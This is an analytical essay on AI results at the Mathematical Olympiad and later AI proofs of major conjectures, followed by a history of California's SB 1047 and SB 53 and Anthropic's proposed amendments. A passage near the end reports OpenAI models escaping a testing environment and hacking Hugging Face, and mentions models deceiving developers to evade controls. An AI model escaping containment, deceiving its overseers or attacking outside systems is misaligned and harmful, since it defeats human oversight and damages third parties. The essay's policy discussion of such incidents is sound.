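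Christiano confirmed that he had lost, and the Manifold market resolved to yes. His 4 percent forecast about the hardest problem held up, since P6 counted as the hardest under the rule in 2025. The Metaculus question stayed open because neither winning model was open-source, and an estimate there after the contest was August 2026.

Being right about the Olympiad is weak evidence that Yudkowsky is also right about catastrophe. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his own intuition about a field in which he had never worked. In the tournament, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of four questions about AI benchmarks, including the IMO, an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. Both groups underestimated AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential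 risk.

### Did the gold teach anything?

Epoch AI argued that little could be learned from the 2025 contest because its set of problems was odd. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale on which 50 is "brutal". The machines solved the five problems he rated 25 or less, but not the sixth, which he rated 50. DeepMind's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40, P6, in 2024. The contest therefore showed only that AI's limit lay somewhere between medium and brutal. Epoch AI saw nothing creative in the proofs, but it did see a gain in reliability, since each model could submit only one answer per problem and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

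This view is right about the difficulty of the problems, but it understates the result. Before the contest, Epoch AI had estimated a 60 percent chance that some language model would solve at least three problems, but only a 5 percent chance that one would solve P3 or P6 or find a creative solution. The models solved five, including P3. That P3 was unusually easy, but the forecast had made no allowance for an easy one. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on newly published contests, found that the models available to the public at the time scored below 40 percent on the same exam.

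The 2026 results were less open to dispute. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese companies, submitted solutions to the organisers in Shanghai under a time limit and reported perfect scores, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. An investor who gave the problems to four other models reported a perfect 42 points for each. A perfect score requires solving the problems in every subject, including combinatorics.

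Costs had also fallen, which bears on Gowers's question about how much computing harder problems would require. The software company Cline had eight models attempt the 2026 problems and arranged blind grading. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the cheapest model to reach gold was an open one that scored 30 points, one above the threshold, for 12 cents.

### From contest problems to open conjectures

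After the 2025 golds, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the result immensely impressive but said it obviously did not mean that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles, though he said AI might soon overcome some or all of them.

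Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof working with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

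Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts that in September OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI released more than 370 further results, including a proof of Barnette's conjecture. The conjecture is about paths through networks, so it belongs to combinatorics, the subject in which AlphaProof had failed. Willison quotes a reader who had worked on the conjecture on and off for 24 years and felt sad "in a far-off way" to see it solved.

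The "narrow distribution" objection was a sound warning about what an Olympiad medal proves, but it failed as a forecast. Nobody could have prepared a model for the Riemann hypothesis with similar solved problems, because there weren't any. Human help explains part of Claude's success on it, since Alpöge guided Claude for months, but it explains much less of OpenAI's October release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most results in that release came from a single prompt. These problems still resemble Olympiad problems in that people had already chosen them and stated them precisely. The answers also still need to be explained. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years.

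## Anthropic's proposed amendments and what became of them

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic sent Buffy Wicks a letter headed "Support if Amended". Anthropic did not support SB 1047 as written and promised support only if legislators made all of its changes. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the result.

Like the bill's sponsors, Anthropic expected AI models to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and thought companies had too little incentive to prevent it. They disagreed over who should decide which precautions were good enough. Under Anthropic's scheme, every developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before any catastrophe, the state would mainly act against developers that had no protocol, ignored theirs or lied about it. If a catastrophe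 happened, a poor protocol would count against the developer in court, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first in the industry and less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that fixing rules in law this early could lock the industry into poor practices, and that the officials writing the guidance would never have built such a model. Liability would leave the choice of precautions to the people who knew the models best, and developers who thought the risks imaginary could ignore them "at their own peril".

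In the letter, Anthropic also explained why developers should answer for what other people do with their models. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court blames the manufacturer, because it could not have prevented the attack. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

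The July bill contained few detailed technical rules, since developers were to write their own protocols, so the point about immature science, though a strong argument against such rules, applied to little of it. Anthropic mainly objected to the state's power to sue over a protocol it considered inadequate when nothing had yet gone wrong.

### What the legislature changed

On 15 August Wicks's committee passed the bill with amendments that Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses finally passed.

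| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Granted? |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only the duty to have and follow a protocol, honesty about it, and protection from imminent catastrophic risk | Large fines for developers only after harm or under an imminent threat; court orders possible for any violation | Mostly |
| Consider the protocol's quality when judging "reasonable care" | Quality is "relevant but not conclusive" | Yes |
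| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but the Government Operations Agency inherits its main powers | Partly |
| Drop uniform pricing | Dropped | Yes |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Kept | No |
| Protect only employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Still protects contractors, and warnings about any dangerous model | Mostly not |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Yes |
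| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million minimum, with no 10 percent rule | Partly |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Still 72 hours | No |

Mowshowitz made a similar assessment in *AI #78* and judged the whistleblower request largely met. The bill's text doesn't support that. Contractors no longer had to run their own reporting channels, but the broad protections that Anthropic had objected to remained. He explained that the 72-hour deadline for incident reports matched an existing rule for cybersecurity incidents.

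The missing 10 percent rule would have mattered more as models became more expensive. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's threshold for fine-tuning would have been $100 million, ten times the bill's.

On enforcement, the final text restricted fines before harm occurred but dropped the July text's limits on court orders against a model. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, plays down the second change. He points out that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The Attorney General would therefore have kept a power to act early, but it would have been hard to use.

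Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar "reasonable care" throughout. But not every change favoured developers. The final bill brought the first independent audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and let the Government Operations Agency set binding rules for auditors.

### Would liability have been enough?

Mowshowitz had harshly criticized the letter two weeks before these amendments. He called its framing "highly disingenuous" because Anthropic claimed to preserve the bill's "safety core" while proposing to remove most of the bill. In his view, what remained would oblige other companies to do what Anthropic already did and require nothing new of Anthropic. He saw one large benefit in abolishing the Frontier Model Division, since he thought a new agency was the most credible source of future overregulation. But without it, nobody in the state government would be responsible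 for reading the protocols and noticing a bad one.

He also found that the letter worded its liability rule in two ways. In one passage, a developer shares liability if its protocol "falls short of best practices" in a way that contributed to the catastrophe. In another, the protocol's quality is one factor in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. The difference could decide a case in which a developer follows an excellent protocol but carelessly ignores a warning about a danger that the protocol doesn't mention. Under existing law, victims could sue. If the first passage set a condition for liability, they would lose, and the rule would be weaker than existing law. Under the second, the good protocol would help the developer's defense but would not be enough to decide the case.

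Mowshowitz presumed that Anthropic meant the second. The letter supports his reading because it describes the aim as strengthening existing law. The legislature also chose that version and added that the bill did not limit other laws.

A more basic objection came up on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers who worry about AI risk. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so liability gives it no added reason to avoid damage beyond that amount. One commenter imagined a developer worth $5 billion. The threat of a lawsuit would properly deter it from risking $1 billion of damage, because it would have to pay the full amount, but it could lose only its $5 billion if its model caused a $400 billion catastrophe.

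A precaution that cut the probability of the larger catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth 0.001 × $400 billion = $400 million to society, but only 0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million to the company. If the precaution cost $6 million, a company that considered only its own losses would reject it, even though society would gain nearly 70 times that amount. The July bill allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a $100 million model. If skipping the precaution were a violation and the company would more likely than not receive the maximum fine, the expected fine would exceed $5 million and give the company a stronger incentive to take the precaution than its liability for damages would.

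The argument is sound, though it leaves out motives other than money, such as the managers' own wish to survive. It is also weaker for richer companies, and if smaller disasters come first and serve as warnings. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay for the risk in advance if insurers could price it. In a longer analysis on the forum, one writer pointed out that suing over a bad testing plan was the bill's main means of both preventing a catastrophe and imposing pointless costs. The writer was unsure whether the bill was good or bad overall, and doubted that courts without technical experts would judge protocols better than the new agency.

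Anthropic's letter would still have let the state act before harm occurred on four grounds: missing protocols, failures to implement them, false statements and "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". Mowshowitz was therefore wrong to complain of a "total lack" of such enforcement. The last of these grounds covers the case that worried him most, but it would have been hard to use. The state has to know about a danger before it can intervene, and Anthropic also wanted to abolish the agency that would look for dangers and to narrow the protection for employees who might report them.

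Mowshowitz cautioned that, according to his sources, the letter was neither Anthropic's actual proposal nor what it required in return for its support. This fits with the company later becoming more favorable to a bill that met only some of its requests.

### Other bargaining that week

Much of the argument that summer concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The journalist Timothy Lee argued that the bill would discourage companies such as Meta from releasing them, because a developer cannot give reasonable assurance about a model when anyone can remove its safeguards. Mowshowitz thought Lee's article was the best sceptical one on the bill so far. He agreed that Meta could not protect the safeguards, but saw this as a reason to be careful before a release that could not be undone. He also said Meta would be liable only if it had taken an unreasonable risk and the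 model had made a real difference to the harm. Lee welcomed the August amendments but remained unconvinced that California needed such a law.

Critics accused Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest, because the centre's sister organisation had co-sponsored the bill and he held adviser's shares in a startup that evaluates AI models. He gave up the shares without compensation. Mowshowitz called the charge baseless and noted that the investors making it had far more money at stake. Still, a bill that required testing and audits could have benefited such a startup, so Hendrycks was right to give up his shares.

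Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, was perhaps the bill's most prominent critic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, which comes from the sponsors' side, summarises the firm's argument that the bill would stifle innovation, close small businesses and let China take the lead. The claim about small businesses is hard to reconcile with the bill's threshold of $100 million per model.

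### From "likely outweigh" to the veto

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote again, in a letter from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Governor Gavin Newsom. Amodei judged the amended bill to be halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He still worried about the audit rules and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred, but he expected the burden to be manageable. He also thought that AI might enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years and that Congress would not act in time.

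This fell just short of an endorsement. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to support the bill publicly and had said that neutrality would disappoint him.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the bill. Members of Newsom's own party had opposed the bill. Eight California members of Congress had asked him to reject it, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

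Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it selected models by size and cost, while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

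The first objection is fair, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. It can't have been decisive, though, since the law Newsom signed a year later also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group still recommended much of what Newsom had vetoed, but its report did not seriously discuss liability. Wiener built SB 53 on the group's recommendations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he promised "No liability" when he announced the main amendments. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed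 it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 in July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Must address listed topics, but the developer chooses its own standards |
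| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2028 | None |
| Supervision | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

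SB 53 turns the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 scheme into law. Large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it, and the Attorney General can fine them if they don't, even before any harm occurs. SB 53 omits the third part, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but the new law doesn't strengthen their case. In his August letter, Amodei warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval.

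In issue 75, Mowshowitz had sketched a law much like SB 53, as a bill for 2025 in case SB 1047 failed. It had a transparency part and a liability part. The transparency part would require every developer of a $100 million model to file a protocol, which could say anything, even in effect "lol we're Meta". He judged that this would be better than nothing but not enough. SB 53 is somewhat stronger, because a plan has to explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and handles risks from using the model internally. A weak plan that covered all of these would probably comply, but a joke would not.

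The whistleblower rules also moved towards Anthropic's position. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes that the state will depend on insiders to learn whether companies are complying. Yet SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a danger must rely on older, more general laws. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is covered.

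### The law in late 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its approach has spread to New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, which all rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

SB 53's first serious test went badly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, that can be reportable without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

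The final SB 1047 had defined incidents more broadly, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and the critical failure of a developer's controls. The event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. Lawyers could have argued over "demonstrably", but an escape followed by a successful hack might well have qualified. Wiener told Pho's paper that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. The comparison supports him on this point, although a duty to report the hack would not have prevented it.

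Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, points out that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. California has also begun to restore outside audits of AI, which SB 53 left out. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes new laws that set standards for them, which the governor's office calls the first in the country.

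*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that later rules will need. It also concludes that California must ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.
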